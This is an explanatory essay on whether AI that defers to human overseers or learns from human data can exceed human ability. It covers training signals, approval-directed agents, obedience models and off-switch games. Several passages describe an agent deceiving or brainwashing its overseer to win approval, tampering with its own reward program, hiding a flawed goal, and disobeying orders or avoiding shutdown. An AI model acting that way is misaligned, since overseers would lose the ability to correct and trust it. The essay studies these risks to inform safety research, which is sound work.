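# Would AI that defers to humans be only roughly human-level, and can learning from humans produce superhuman AI?

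## What it means for an AI to defer to, imitate or learn from people

Developers train artificial intelligence (AI) systems largely on material that comes from people: text people wrote, example answers they prepared for training, and their judgments about which of two answers is better. Some safety researchers would rely on people even more and build systems that defer. An AI defers when a human's decision, approval or advice wholly or partly determines what it does. The person it defers to, who may have helpers, is its overseer. Deference is appealing because hardly any overseer would approve of an action that harms her. The worry is that such an AI could do little that she could not have thought of herself.

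There are two separate questions: whether an AI that defers to people inherits its overseer's limits, and whether an AI that learned from people can surpass them. Deference concerns who decides, and learning concerns where the ability comes from, so an AI can do either without the other. A chess program could gain all its skill by playing against itself and still ask a beginner's permission before each move, or it could learn entirely from human games and then play without consulting anybody.

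The short online essay *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* addresses the second question with the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess far better than any of its programmers. It did some of what they did, such as working through several ways the game could go, but much faster and more accurately. This is a fair argument that a pupil need not be limited to the teacher's level. But Deep Blue's programmers wrote much of its method by hand, whereas present-day systems learn theirs, so how far the example applies to them depends on exactly what the learning rewards.

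### Four ways to teach a chess student

A training signal is the information that determines which outputs training makes more likely. Four such signals matter here, and the example of a program learning chess can show how they differ.

Imitation learning trains a model to produce the actions or words that a human produced in the same situation. In chess, the model sees a position from a real game, guesses the player's move, and is adjusted toward the actual move, over and over. Whoever supplies the examples is called the demonstrator, which can also be another program. Maia, a set of chess networks introduced in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), learns this way. It uses the design of AlphaZero, a chess program that taught itself, but predicts the next move a human made instead of the best move. Maia has a separate network for each band of players, from a rating of 1100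 (a casual player) to 1900 (a strong amateur), and each did best at predicting players near its own band. The worst result was 46% of moves predicted correctly, when the 1900 network was tested on 1100-rated players. The far stronger engines Stockfish and Leela did no better than that at any level of human play, so playing well and playing like a person are evidently different skills. Human games to learn from are plentiful, and the training set for *Maia-2* (2024), a later version, held 169 million of them.

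This signal does not identify blunders. If 1100-rated players usually lose a knight in some position, the imitator scores highest by losing it too.

The student can instead seek approval. Before each move, it estimates how highly its teacher would rate every available move if she thought about it at length, then plays the one with the highest expected rating. A program that works like this is called an approval-directed agent, and it is an almost pure case of deference. The teacher need not be present or able to come up with the move herself, so long as she would favour it on examination. But the agent will not play a move it has worked out to be winning if she would rate it poorly even on reflection.

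A student that learns from ratings also depends on the teacher's opinion, but only during training. She marks a batch of its moves, or picks the better of two, and training shifts the student toward the kind of move that earns good marks. The student then plays on its own. Her marks may have been hasty, and she has no say over positions that come up later. In practice this is hard to separate from approval-seeking, because a program can usually predict approval only by learning from approvals people have actually given. The remaining difference is whether her considered verdict on the current move still has authority.

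Finally, the student can play games and learn from who wins. This is reinforcement learning, in which the student tries actions and those that score well become more likely. Learning from ratings can use the same method, with the teacher's marks as the reward. Tom Cunningham (2023) argues in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* that a program playing itself is not imitating anybody, since it trains against a non-human standard and observes directly whether it has won. Chess is a checkable task, meaning one whose result can be marked without human judgement, whether by a program, a proof checker or a game score.

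An invented chess position shows how differently the four can behave. Suppose that, of a hundred club players, sixty take an undefended pawn, thirty bring out a knight and ten retreat a rook. Taking the pawn falls into a trap, while the retreat wins, though only a dozen moves later. The imitator takes the pawn about six times in ten, and more often under low-temperature sampling, which makes a model choose its most probable outputs more often than their predicted share. The teacher, given fifteen minutes, spots the trap, likes the knight move and finds the retreat timid, so the approval-seeking student moves the knight. The student of ratings may do the same, or it may take the pawn if the teacher's quick ratings tended to favour winning material. Only the student that learns from results is pushed toward the rook retreat, and it must happen to try the retreat often enough in practice for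 the wins to affect its training. These outcomes depend on the teacher, who would approve of the retreat if she could consult a chess engine.

### The same signals in language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, first learn to imitate a vast body of mostly human text. In this stage, called pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which is not yet an assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, explains that a base model continues a user's text instead of answering it. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because plenty of its training text consists of lists of questions.

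Next, in supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate demonstrations, each an instruction paired with a good response. Cunningham points out that this is still imitation, but with more weight on the people the developer pays to write responses. It improves scores on most tests, but he suspects it also has a drawback, because these people are mostly not experts, and a model that predicts them may make less use of the specialist knowledge scattered through the text it was first trained on.

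The next method is human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers or pick the one they prefer from a pair, and the developer uses these judgments as a training signal. People cannot judge every answer in a long training run, so a smaller network trained to predict their preferences more often does it. The model now learns from how people rate answers rather than how they write them, and a person may recognise a good answer that she could not have written. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks removes the human judge. A program checks whether a mathematical answer matches the correct one or whether software passes its tests, and the result determines the model's reward.

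Approval before action is easier to see in how a system is used than in how it is trained. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model it released in September 2026, describes a system that fills in routine gaps itself, asks a question when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for the user on consequential decisions. This is partial deference, because the user settles a few large choices and hardly any of the small ones.

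A training signal determines what a model is rewarded for but not what mechanism it develops to earn the reward, so the signal's name is a limited guide to how the model works. The essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes an example. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is literally next-token prediction. They found that Claude represents its place in the line along a helix in a six-dimensional space, and does something like comparing numbers by rotating such curves. Training on human words selected for this method because it improved the predictions, though no human author had put it into the text.

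### Four grades of "superhuman"

The other half of the question, surpassing people, needs as much care, starting with which people. In 2023, by Cunningham's account, the best model scored 84% on MATH, a collection of hard mathematics problems. A doctoral student in computer science who did not especially like mathematics had scored about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad 90%. Whether the model was superhuman depended on who else had sat the test. (Current models are well past both.)

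Cunningham therefore distinguishes four grades: weak, medium, strong and super-strong. The right answer to a question is *a*, the machine's answer is *m* and person *i*'s answer is *hᵢ*. The machine's error is E[(*a* − *m*)²], the squared difference between its answer and the right one, averaged over all the questions. Each grade requires that error to be no larger than some human benchmark.

Suppose three players judge how many pawns White is ahead in two positions. Both positions are level, so the right answer is 0 each time. Ann answers 1 and 2, Ben answers 3 and 0, and Carla answers 5 and 4. In the last column of the table, Carla's errors are the same size but in the opposite direction, −5 and −4.

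| Grade | The machine's error may not exceed | Formula | Carla too high | Carla too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average person's error | average over *i* of E[(*a* − *hᵢ*)²] | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Medium | the error of the averaged answer | E[(*a* − average of *hᵢ*)²] | 6.5 | 0.3 |
| Strong | the error of the best single person | smallest over *i* of E[(*a* − *hᵢ*)²] | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Super-strong | the error of the best person on each question | E[smallest over *i* of (*a* − *hᵢ*)²] | 0.5 | 0.5 |

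Ann is the best single player, with an average squared miss of 2.5. When all three players err in the same direction, averaging their answers helps only a little, and Ann alone comfortably beats the average. When Carla errs the other way, the mistakes nearly cancel, and the average beats Ann by a wide margin. Cunningham therefore says that the medium and strong grades can't be ranked, because which is harder depends on whether people's errors cancel. As the last column shows, medium and super-strong can't be ranked either, although their names suggest an order. A machine that was always off by 0.6 of a pawn would have an average squared miss of 0.36, which meets the super-strong condition but not the medium one.

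Still, the super-strong grade matters most. A machine that copied Ann on the first position and Ben on the second would score exactly 0.5 while giving only answers that people had already given. To score below 0.5, it must come closer to the truth on some question than every person in the group. Cunningham thinks imitation can easily reach the other three grades, by smoothing out noise and combining people's expertise, but that beating the best person on each question takes something further. He describes five mechanisms in all.

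Many tests also can't detect superhuman answers. Most image recognition tests treat human labels as the truth, so a model loses a mark if it spots a dog that the labeller missed. Cunningham suggests testing models on photographs of scenes whose contents the tester already knows, or on pictures blurred after people have labelled the sharp versions. Some tasks, such as interpreting a sentence, allow no such fix, because a sentence means more or less what competent readers take it to mean. A machine can be more consistent than individual readers, but it can hardly be right if it disagrees with all of them.

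### Quality, speed and breadth

All four grades measure the quality of answers. People also call a system superhuman when it is faster or cheaper than a person, or can do more kinds of thing. A copy of a 1500-rated chess player that moves in a millisecond is still a 1500-rated player in any game where its opponent has time to think. OpenAI sells speed separately. GPT-6 Astra's fast mode delivers the same model's output up to twice as quickly at twice the price. New models often improve in several ways at once, which makes the different kinds of improvement easy to confuse. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer software, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes a task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes, but either gain could have come without the other.

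Greater speed can also improve the quality of a system's answers. Deep Blue played well in large part because it was fast and had a method that turned extra calculation into better moves. Without such a method, a faster system only gives the same answer sooner.

An AI could also exceed people in breadth. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 5, lists languages from Chinese and Spanish to Basque, Breton and Korean. Hardly anyone alive reads all of these, and the model could read more languages than any person while reading Breton worse than a Breton speaker does. Breadth alone can earn the strong grade. On a test that mixes law, medicine and plumbing, a system that is competent at all three may beat the best single person, who is superb at one and hopeless at the other two, without outdoing a specialist in any of them. Actual systems are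 uneven as well as broad. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls their abilities "jagged": in early 2026 the leading systems performed at gold-medal level in mathematics competitions, but simple errors could still derail them in projects with many steps.

### Mixed signals in current systems

The leading developers mix these signals rather than training a model only by imitation or only from results. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including software code, synthetic text and the preference data that it used in reinforcement learning. For its September 2026 models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also describes paid workers who choose between outputs, and it examines how the models behaved in their reinforcement learning environments. Google (2026) lists similar data for its Gemini models: web documents, code, images, audio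 and video for pretraining, then instruction data, reinforcement learning data and human-preference data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's models learn through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, to try different strategies and to recognise their own mistakes. The models also wait for the user on large decisions, so all four signals are present, in very unequal amounts.

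Synthetic text complicates this further because it comes from an earlier model that was already shaped by ratings and checkable tasks. A new model that imitates such text is copying a demonstrator whose ability did not all come from people. Developers do this on purpose in distillation, a common shortcut in which they train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Imitating a machine that is already past the human level may well produce ability past that level, but that is little evidence of what imitating humans can do.

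When GPT-6 Astra helps to tighten a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, we can't tell from the result how much of its ability came from trillions of words of human writing, from human ratings or from practice against a checker. The same problem arose on a smaller scale with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. It learned extensively from human games, also practised against itself, and beat the best human players, so its wins didn't show how much the human games had contributed. AlphaGo Zero then learned from self-play alone and became stronger still. There has been no equivalent experiment with leading language models, which all start from human text. Chess researchers have tested the opposite case, learning from human games alone. The models in *Transcendence* (2024) were trained on records of those games, with no reward for winning, and under low-temperature sampling they outscored the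 players whose games they had copied.

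## The view that an AI which defers can do no better than its human overseers

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed the approval-directed agent in 2014 as an alternative to machines that pursue goals. His essay *Approval directed agents*, which the website Arbital later carried, imagines a human overseer named Hugh and an AI agent named Arthur.

Like the approval-seeking chess student, Arthur takes the action it expects Hugh to rate highest. It predicts the rating, from 0 to 1, that Hugh would give if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. Hugh can enter a real rating whenever he likes, even for an action Arthur did not take, and Arthur then updates its predictions.

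Christiano concedes early in his essay that deference caps ability. He writes that Arthur, the AI, acts only on what looks good to both itself and Hugh, its human overseer, so the quality of its decisions can't exceed the lesser of Arthur's ability and Hugh's.

### The lesser of two abilities

We can see where the rule comes from by assigning made-up numbers to the earlier chess position, where retreating the rook was best and the pawn was a trap.

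| Move | Real chance of winning | Hugh's considered rating | A weak Arthur's guess at that rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retreat the rook | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Bring out the knight | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Take the pawn | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

The weak Arthur takes the pawn because it mispredicts what Hugh would think. An Arthur that predicts Hugh perfectly brings out the knight and wins 55% of the time, as Hugh would if he chose for himself after the same hours of thought. Improving Arthur further changes nothing. If Hugh is replaced by a grandmaster whose ratings of the moves match the real chances of winning, the perfect predictor retreats the rook, but a weak Arthur may still take the pawn.

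Let *r*(*a*) be Hugh's considered rating of action *a*, and *v*(*a*) the action's real worth. Arthur picks the action with the highest expected rating, E[*r*(*a*)]. Once Arthur knows Hugh's ratings exactly, E[*r*(*a*)] equals *r*(*a*), so Arthur picks the action Hugh rates highest, which is by definition the one Hugh would choose. The real worth *v*(*a*) affects Arthur's choice only through Hugh's opinion of it. Even if Arthur knew for certain that the rook retreat wins seven games in ten, it would still move the knight, because Hugh rates that move higher.

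Christiano uses chess to make the same admission, noting that an optimal player would make the moves that are actually good rather than the ones Hugh thinks are good. Relying on Hugh's judgment could make an AI play much worse, since strong engines and human players often choose different moves. Hugh would accept some of the engines' choices after a few hours of study, but probably not a move whose purpose becomes clear only twenty moves later.

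The rule is approximate, since a lucky misprediction could lead Arthur to a better move than Hugh would have picked. "Hugh's ability" also means his ability to judge options at leisure, which may be well above his ability to play under time pressure. Those who think a deferring AI can outperform people emphasize that gap, but it only raises the limit on Arthur's performance and doesn't remove it.

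### A bridge with a 1% chance of collapse

Hugh's knowledge matters, but so does the way he gives ratings. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold.

Suppose Hugh always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0. Crossing is best if the bridge is sound, and staying put is best if it isn't. With a 1% risk of collapse, the expected rating is 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for staying put, so Arthur drives across. Under these ratings it would also cross at a 49% risk, because it picks whichever action is more likely to be best.

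This is worse than either of them would do alone. Hugh knows the state of the bridge, so he would never drive onto a bad one. Arthur had enough information that it would have stopped if it had been weighing a wrecked car against a short delay. The lesser of their two abilities limits how well the pair can do, but careless ratings can evidently make them do much worse than that.

Christiano offers two fixes and would probably use both. One is to make the ratings reflect the stakes, so that driving onto a bridge that collapses is rated very badly and excessive caution is penalized only slightly. He gives no figures, but suppose a safe crossing earns 1, a collapse 0 and staying put 0.995. With a 1% chance of collapse, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. That is below the 0.995 for staying put, so Arthur doesn't cross. It would cross only if the risk were below 0.5%.

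The other fix is to judge the decision by what Arthur knew at the time, so that crossing gets a high rating only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. This is easier if Hugh understands what Arthur was considering and why, which is hard if Arthur is smarter than Hugh.

Even with good ratings, Arthur stays off a bridge that is 99% likely to be sound and that Hugh may well know to be sound. The limit here is Arthur's, because he can't use Hugh's knowledge if he can't predict what Hugh would say. Arthur could fix this by asking Hugh, and Christiano wants Hugh to approve of being consulted, sometimes even when Arthur has already predicted him correctly.

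### When the overseer sits inside the planning

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, describes a harsher version of the limit in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). IDA is Christiano's later scheme for strengthening overseers with AI helpers, and Byrnes doubts it would work very well. He builds on Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), which compares approval-direction to a known remedy for machines that tamper with their own rewards.

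A machine that maximises the future output of its scoring program has an incentive to rewrite the program so that it awards top marks. The remedy is to score every plan with the current program, which would give that rewrite a low score. Similarly, a machine that maximises a person's eventual verdict has an incentive to deceive or manipulate her. If it instead evaluates plans by her present judgment, a plan to brainwash her scores badly because she currently objects to being brainwashed.

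No person could do this job, because the plans would be in the AI's own internal terms, which people can't read, and Byrnes expects billions or trillions of them. He points out that even one human going about his day considers several plans a second. Developers would have to train an imitation of the overseer, built into the AI's planning, to rate each idea as it comes up.

What the overseer needs to understand depends on whether she rates the AI's finished results or an imitation of her rates its ideas as it works. If the AI is inventing new nanotechnology, she can test the finished device without understanding how the AI arrived at it, though the AI then again has an incentive to fool her. An imitation working inside the AI has to rate half-formed ideas, such as Byrnes's invented example of a plan to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". Neither the overseer nor a faithful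 imitation of her has any idea what that means, so there is no sensible rating to predict. In the chess position, Hugh misjudged the rook move but at least understood it.

Byrnes calls this an alignment tax, meaning ability that developers give up for safety. Demski had raised a similar worry about how approval-directed systems could compete with systems that plan ahead.

A commenter on Byrnes's post replied that the AI did not start with the strange concept either and must have built it from other concepts. Developers could therefore reward the AI for explaining the concept until the simulated overseer understands it, and an idea that defies all explanation may be nonsense. This seems partly right to me as an account of how people learn physics, but an overseer who learns every new concept from the AI is poorly placed to judge the AI's work.

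People do seem to imagine how someone they admire would judge them. In Byrnes's example, a man takes pride in his honesty because someone he admires prizes it. He could win that person's real approval later by tricking them into thinking him honest, but he imagines them being appalled by the plan now, so he drops it. Byrnes adds, in the discussion under the post, that the admired figure could be Jesus or a cartoon character. Neither could assess an idea in string theory, yet a string theorist might still behave as she thinks they would wish. If an AI could work this way, its overseer's ignorance would limit how well its conduct was judged, but not its ability in physics.

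Byrnes does not claim to know how to build such a thing. Four months later, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he was wary of approval as a motive. He argues that an AI that wants people's immediate approval flatters them, and one that wants their eventual approval brainwashes them. He also describes a dilemma about learned judgments in general. If developers keep updating them from new human labels, the labels eventually stop matching what anyone intended, as new technologies put the AI in unfamiliar situations. If they stop, the judgments lose their old meaning as the AI's concepts change. The same dilemma would apply to an imitation overseer, so it might not even stay as good as the person it copied.

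### What obedience costs

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) mathematically analyzes a cruder form of deference, doing literally what one is told. In the model, a human supervises a robot over many rounds. Each round she orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. Both want what is best for her. An action's value is a weighted sum of its features, θ·φ(*a*), where φ(*a*) lists the features and θ is how much she cares about each. She knows θ, and the robot has to infer it from her orders.

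She also makes mistakes. The probability that she orders an action is proportional to exp(value/β), so she nearly always orders the best action when β is close to 0 and orders at random when β is very large.

The robot's autonomy advantage, Δ, is the extra value it expects to obtain by making its own choice instead of following the human's order. The advantage is zero whenever the robot obeys, because its choice is then the same as the order. A robot that always obeys can therefore do no better than the human's own decisions allow, and it must sometimes disobey to gain any advantage.

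The theorem concerns a robot that averages over all the preferences its human overseer might have, weighted by how well they fit her orders so far, and takes the action that is best for that average. On average, this robot never does worse than one that always obeys, because obeying is always one of its options and it picks the best option given everything it has seen. It matches the obedient robot throughout only if the overseer is perfectly rational.

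Suppose she values coffee one unit more than tea and β is 1. She orders coffee *e*/(*e* + 1) of the time, or 73%, and tea by mistake the other 27%, so the obedient robot loses an average of 0.27 units a day. A robot that has watched her long enough avoids this loss by serving coffee every day. If β is 2, she orders coffee only 62% of the time, and the eventual gain rises to 0.38. The robot can eventually gain more by overriding a more erratic person's mistaken orders, but it takes longer to learn what she wants because her orders are weaker evidence.

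This result is strong for literal orders but weaker for Christiano's agent, Arthur. Arthur's overseer, Hugh, rates actions after hours of thought, so many of his mistakes would disappear before they affected Arthur, though any that survived reflection would still affect him. The model also assumes that the robot knows every action's features and is uncertain only about the human's preferences. It measures how much is lost when an already competent robot obeys, and doesn't address how the robot became competent.

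The result also depends on the robot having the right model of her. Suppose she prefers coffee in the morning and tea in the evening, by one unit each time, and the robot's model leaves out the time of day. If she gives two morning orders for every evening one, 58% of her orders are for coffee, so the robot always serves coffee. Compared with the obedient robot, it gains her 0.27 on each morning order but loses her 0.73 on each evening one, which leaves her worse off by about 0.06 per order on average.

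Milli and colleagues found this pattern in simulations with ten actions and ten features. Robots that lacked relevant features disobeyed too much and could do worse than obedient ones. Robots with superfluous features were more obedient than robots with the true model, but eventually gained the full advantage over obedient robots. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few. Wrong assumptions about β, which represents how erratic the human is, did less harm, at least for a simpler robot that acts on whichever preferences make the human's orders most likely. That robot makes the same choices whatever value of β it assumes.

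That simpler robot can also test whether its model is missing features. If the model is correct, the robot should almost always agree with a person's first order, since some set of preferences will usually make that order the best choice. The researchers had the robot obey ten orders unconditionally and check, for each, whether it would have obeyed if that order were its only evidence. If it would often have refused, its model probably lacks something, and it keeps obeying. Robots with this test did better than robots without it when features were missing, and no worse when the model was complete. The researchers recommend aiming for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but erring on the side of obedience in the meantime.

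### Why accept the limit?

Christiano accepts this limit for the sake of safety. In a companion essay on Arbital, he writes that agents of this kind have only as much foresight as their users, and that in some sense this is why they are robust. The agent doesn't take an action if people can't see how it would help them, which rules out both brilliant and disastrous plans that nobody can understand.

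Christiano also expects such agents to fail gently. He argues that if Hugh is bored and rates everything superficially, Hugh gets a half-hearted assistant and soon notices. By contrast, a machine with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem. If Arthur turns out cleverer than anyone expected, the extra intelligence is wasted. Christiano considers this a serious problem, but one that can be fixed by trial and error. If Hugh would want Arthur to shut down when told to, Arthur shuts down, even if it calculates that it would be more useful running.

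People dispute how far this safety extends. Christiano thinks that even a very poor model of people would predict that they don't approve of being killed. By his account, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that a machine might instead learn that people approve of whatever maximises some measure of value, get the measure slightly wrong, and kill them in pursuit of it. Christiano replies that this would be a comically bad prediction of a human. Ryan Carey raises a stronger objection in a comment under the same essay. He grants that actions close to what people ordinarily do may well be safe, but argues that an agent that searches for the highest-rated action can end up with something strange that merely gets a high rating. Christiano himself lists a related danger in *Abstract approval-direction*: an agent could select actions so effectively for approval that just looking at them distorts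 the overseer's judgment. A narrower search would reduce both risks, but it would also leave Arthur fewer good ideas to find.

Researchers still make this tradeoff. On the podcast AXRP (2025), David Lindner described MONA, a training method that rewards each step partly for its immediate outcome and partly for how much sense people think it makes in the long term. The AI can become very good at achieving immediate outcomes. For anything further ahead it relies on human foresight, so a step earns no reward for distant benefits that people can't see.

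Christiano does not think the limit an overseer sets on an AI has to be low. The overseer's ratings are hypothetical, so one person can oversee any number of AIs, and the imagined overseer can have more time, better computers and AI assistants. He writes on Arbital that users need to be roughly the intellectual peers of their machines, but that it seems fine if a person needs days to evaluate a decision the AI makes in seconds.

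Christiano's best argument is that, to guide an AI well, an overseer needs to know everything the AI knows "and nothing more". Suppose an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Hugh, the overseer, doesn't need to find out where the diamond is. If the AI's evidence makes box A 70% likely, and Hugh has that evidence and at least as long to think, he will prefer box A too, so the AI loses nothing by following him.

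That standard is much lower than perfect wisdom, but it is still hard to meet when the AI knows more than any person does. In Byrnes's example of plasma resonances, the overseer doesn't meet it. Christiano proposes that people close the gap with help from existing AI systems, in sessions lasting perhaps a week. He calls it a big open question whether they would then know enough to judge.

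## The view that deferring AI can outperform the people it defers to

The lesser-of-two-abilities rule applies to an AI that follows one person's verdict on everything it does. Many researchers consider looser arrangements in which the person makes some choices and the AI makes the rest. They argue that such an AI can do better than the person because each knows things the other doesn't. How much better depends on the form of deference and on whether anyone can tell which of the two to trust in a given case.

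### Four forms of deference

Suppose a company has to choose between two suppliers for each of 100 orders. An AI picks the better supplier 90% of the time, and a manager 80% of the time. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so that when one is wrong, the other is no more or less likely to be wrong. Then both are right on 72 orders (0.9 × 0.8 = 72%), only the AI is right on 18, only the manager is right on 8, and neither is right on 2.

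The strictest form of deference is a veto on every act. The AI proposes a supplier, and the order goes out only if the manager would have picked the same one. Of 100 orders, 72 go to the right supplier, fewer than either would have managed alone. Only 2 go to the wrong one, compared with 10 if the AI chose by itself, and the other 26 don't go out at all. If a right order earns 1, a missing order earns nothing and a wrong order costs *L*, the company earns 90 − 10*L* with the AI alone and 72 − 2*L* with the veto. The veto is therefore worth having if a wrong order costs more than 2.25 times what a right one earns, which is plausible for surgical implants but unlikely for office stationery.

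The AI could instead hand over only the orders that are hard for it. Suppose it can identify 20 such orders, and that on its own it would get 12 of them right, along with 78 of the other 80. If the manager is right 80% of the time on the hard orders too, she gets 16 of them right, and the total rises to 94. This is more than either would get right alone, and she has looked at only a fifth of the orders. It works because the orders that are hard for the AI are not especially hard for her. If she also got only 12 of the 20 right, the total would stay at 90.

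Machine-learning researchers call training such a rule from data "learning to defer". For each case, the rule has to estimate how likely the AI and the person each are to be right, and pass the case to the person if her advantage is large enough to justify her time. Developers therefore need records of how the person did on similar cases, and the rule goes out of date when the AI or the person improves.

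An AI that asks when it is unsure can also treat the answer as evidence rather than a command. When the two disagree, the manager is right 73% of the time on hard orders, so the AI should defer to her, but the AI is right 91% of the time on easy ones, so it should ignore her answer. The total is again 94, and asking about the easy orders doesn't help because no answer would change the AI's choice. Asking does better than handing over the decision if the manager can also tell the AI how sure she is. For example, a manager who used to work for one of the suppliers might be certain about an order that the AI wrongly thought was easy.

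Finally, the AI could follow what the manager would conclude after long thought, as Christiano proposed. Suppose she would be right 95% of the time after a week's study. An AI that predicted her conclusions perfectly would get 95 of 100 orders right, while the manager, choosing at her usual speed, gets only 80. But if the AI predicted her conclusions correctly only 90% of the time, it would get about 86 right (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05), fewer than if it had followed its own opinion.

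If somebody could pick the better judge for every order, 98 would go right, because the AI and the manager are both wrong on only 2. Nobody can do this reliably without already knowing the answers, so real pairs usually get between 72 and 98 right. The figure of 98 assumes that their errors are independent. If the manager misses every order that the AI misses, choosing between their answers can't get more than 90 right, which the AI achieves alone. Such overlap is likely if both learned from the same sources, or if she reads the AI's reasons before making up her own mind.

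### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues worked out when a machine that wants what is best for a person would defer to her. In their model, a robot is considering one act, which is worth *U* to a human. She knows *U*, but the robot has only probabilities for its possible values. The robot can act at once, which yields *U*, switch itself off, which yields 0, or propose the act and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

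If the human never makes mistakes, waiting for her decision is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, because she allows good actions and stops bad ones. Her decision gives the robot free information, which can't lower the expected value of a good decision-maker's choices.

Suppose the act is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. Acting at once and switching off are then both worth 0 on average. Deferring to a human who never errs is worth 0.5, since half the time the robot gains 1 and half the time she stops it. If she errs with probability *e*, she allows a good act with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so deferring is worth 0.5(1 − *e*) − 0.5*e* = 0.5 − *e*. Deferring to a human who is wrong 30% of the time is therefore still worth 0.2. Deferring is better than acting at once or switching off as long as *e* is below one half, which means her judgment is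 better than chance.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives the example of a cook whose best risotto recipe competes with a new one from a robot. The robot learns her tastes from her choices, and she chooses more or less at random between dishes she can barely tell apart. Although the human is quite fallible and the robot is ignorant, they do better together than either does alone, because the robot contributes an option and the human judges it. The paper also confirms the earlier finding that a robot has to be uncertain about the human's preferences to have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

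The result is less encouraging if the robot is already fairly sure. If it thinks the act is good with probability *p*, above one half, acting at once is worth 2*p* − 1 and waiting is worth *p* − *e*. Waiting is better only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, so the human has to err less often than the robot would. A robot that is 90% sure should not wait for someone who errs 20% of the time, unless a bad outcome would do much more harm than a good one would do good, as with the supplier orders. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler can't judge driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. Milli and colleagues add that the same car should certainly give way to its owner if she tries to take over because it is going too fast in the snow.

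There is a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(*U*) be the probability that the human allows an act worth *U*, π′ the slope of that function, and *C* the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The gain from waiting, compared with the robot's best alternative, is

Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| P(*C*).

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's approval tracks the act's real worth. The second is what the robot would lose if a random event, such as lightning, operated the switch instead of a person. In simulations, a robot created the most value when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Making it more uncertain than its evidence warranted made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

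An overseer's overall error rate can also be misleading. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) model a human who may judge good acts more reliably than bad ones, or the reverse. The value of waiting for her decision is then the chance that the act is good, times the chance that she allows a good act, times the average benefit of a good act, minus the corresponding product for bad acts, with average harm in place of benefit. Suppose good acts gain 1, bad acts lose 5, and an act is equally likely to be good or bad. An overseer who approves everything and one who refuses everything are each wrong half the time, but waiting for the first is worth −2 and waiting for the second is worth 0. People who approve proposals out of habit are therefore poor overseers of dangerous machines, even if most of the proposals are fine.

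All these versions assume that the human knows everything relevant to the act's worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops that assumption and finds that, under the best joint strategy, even an AI helping a perfectly rational person sometimes avoids being switched off. For example, the AI may have seen a test report showing that an act is safe, while the person, who hasn't seen it, would sensibly refuse. Deferring would then prevent a good act. Letting the two communicate more never lowers their best expected result, but a limited channel can make the AI defer less often. This matters most in cases like Byrnes's example of plasma resonances, where the AI can't fully explain its idea to its overseer.

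### Agents that query a mentor

The off-switch game involves a single decision, but Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that makes decisions indefinitely and relies on a mentor less and less. The agent considers many possible models of how the world works and updates the probability of each as it learns. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches, say, 95%. It then scores each plan by the lowest expected reward under any of those models, and follows the plan with the highest score.

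An agent this cautious would hardly ever try anything new, so it can hand a decision to a mentor, who may be a person. To decide whether to ask, it picks one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to how much it believes them. If the reward that mentor would earn in that world exceeds the agent's own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The agent also defers to the mentor whenever its worst-case estimate is zero. It therefore asks more often when the mentor has a good chance of doing much better.

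Cohen and Hutter prove two things about the long run, both with probability 1. The chance that the agent asks at any given step falls towards zero, and its own policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's would from the same position:

lim inf (*V*(agent) − *V*(mentor)) ≥ 0,

where *V* is expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less.

The proof assumes that the true world is among the agent's models and that the mentor's actual way of choosing is among its models of mentors. It also assumes that the agent observes a reward after every action and that the real rewards never fall below some small positive amount. There is no bound on how long the agent takes to catch up, and in its general form the agent would need far too much computation to build.

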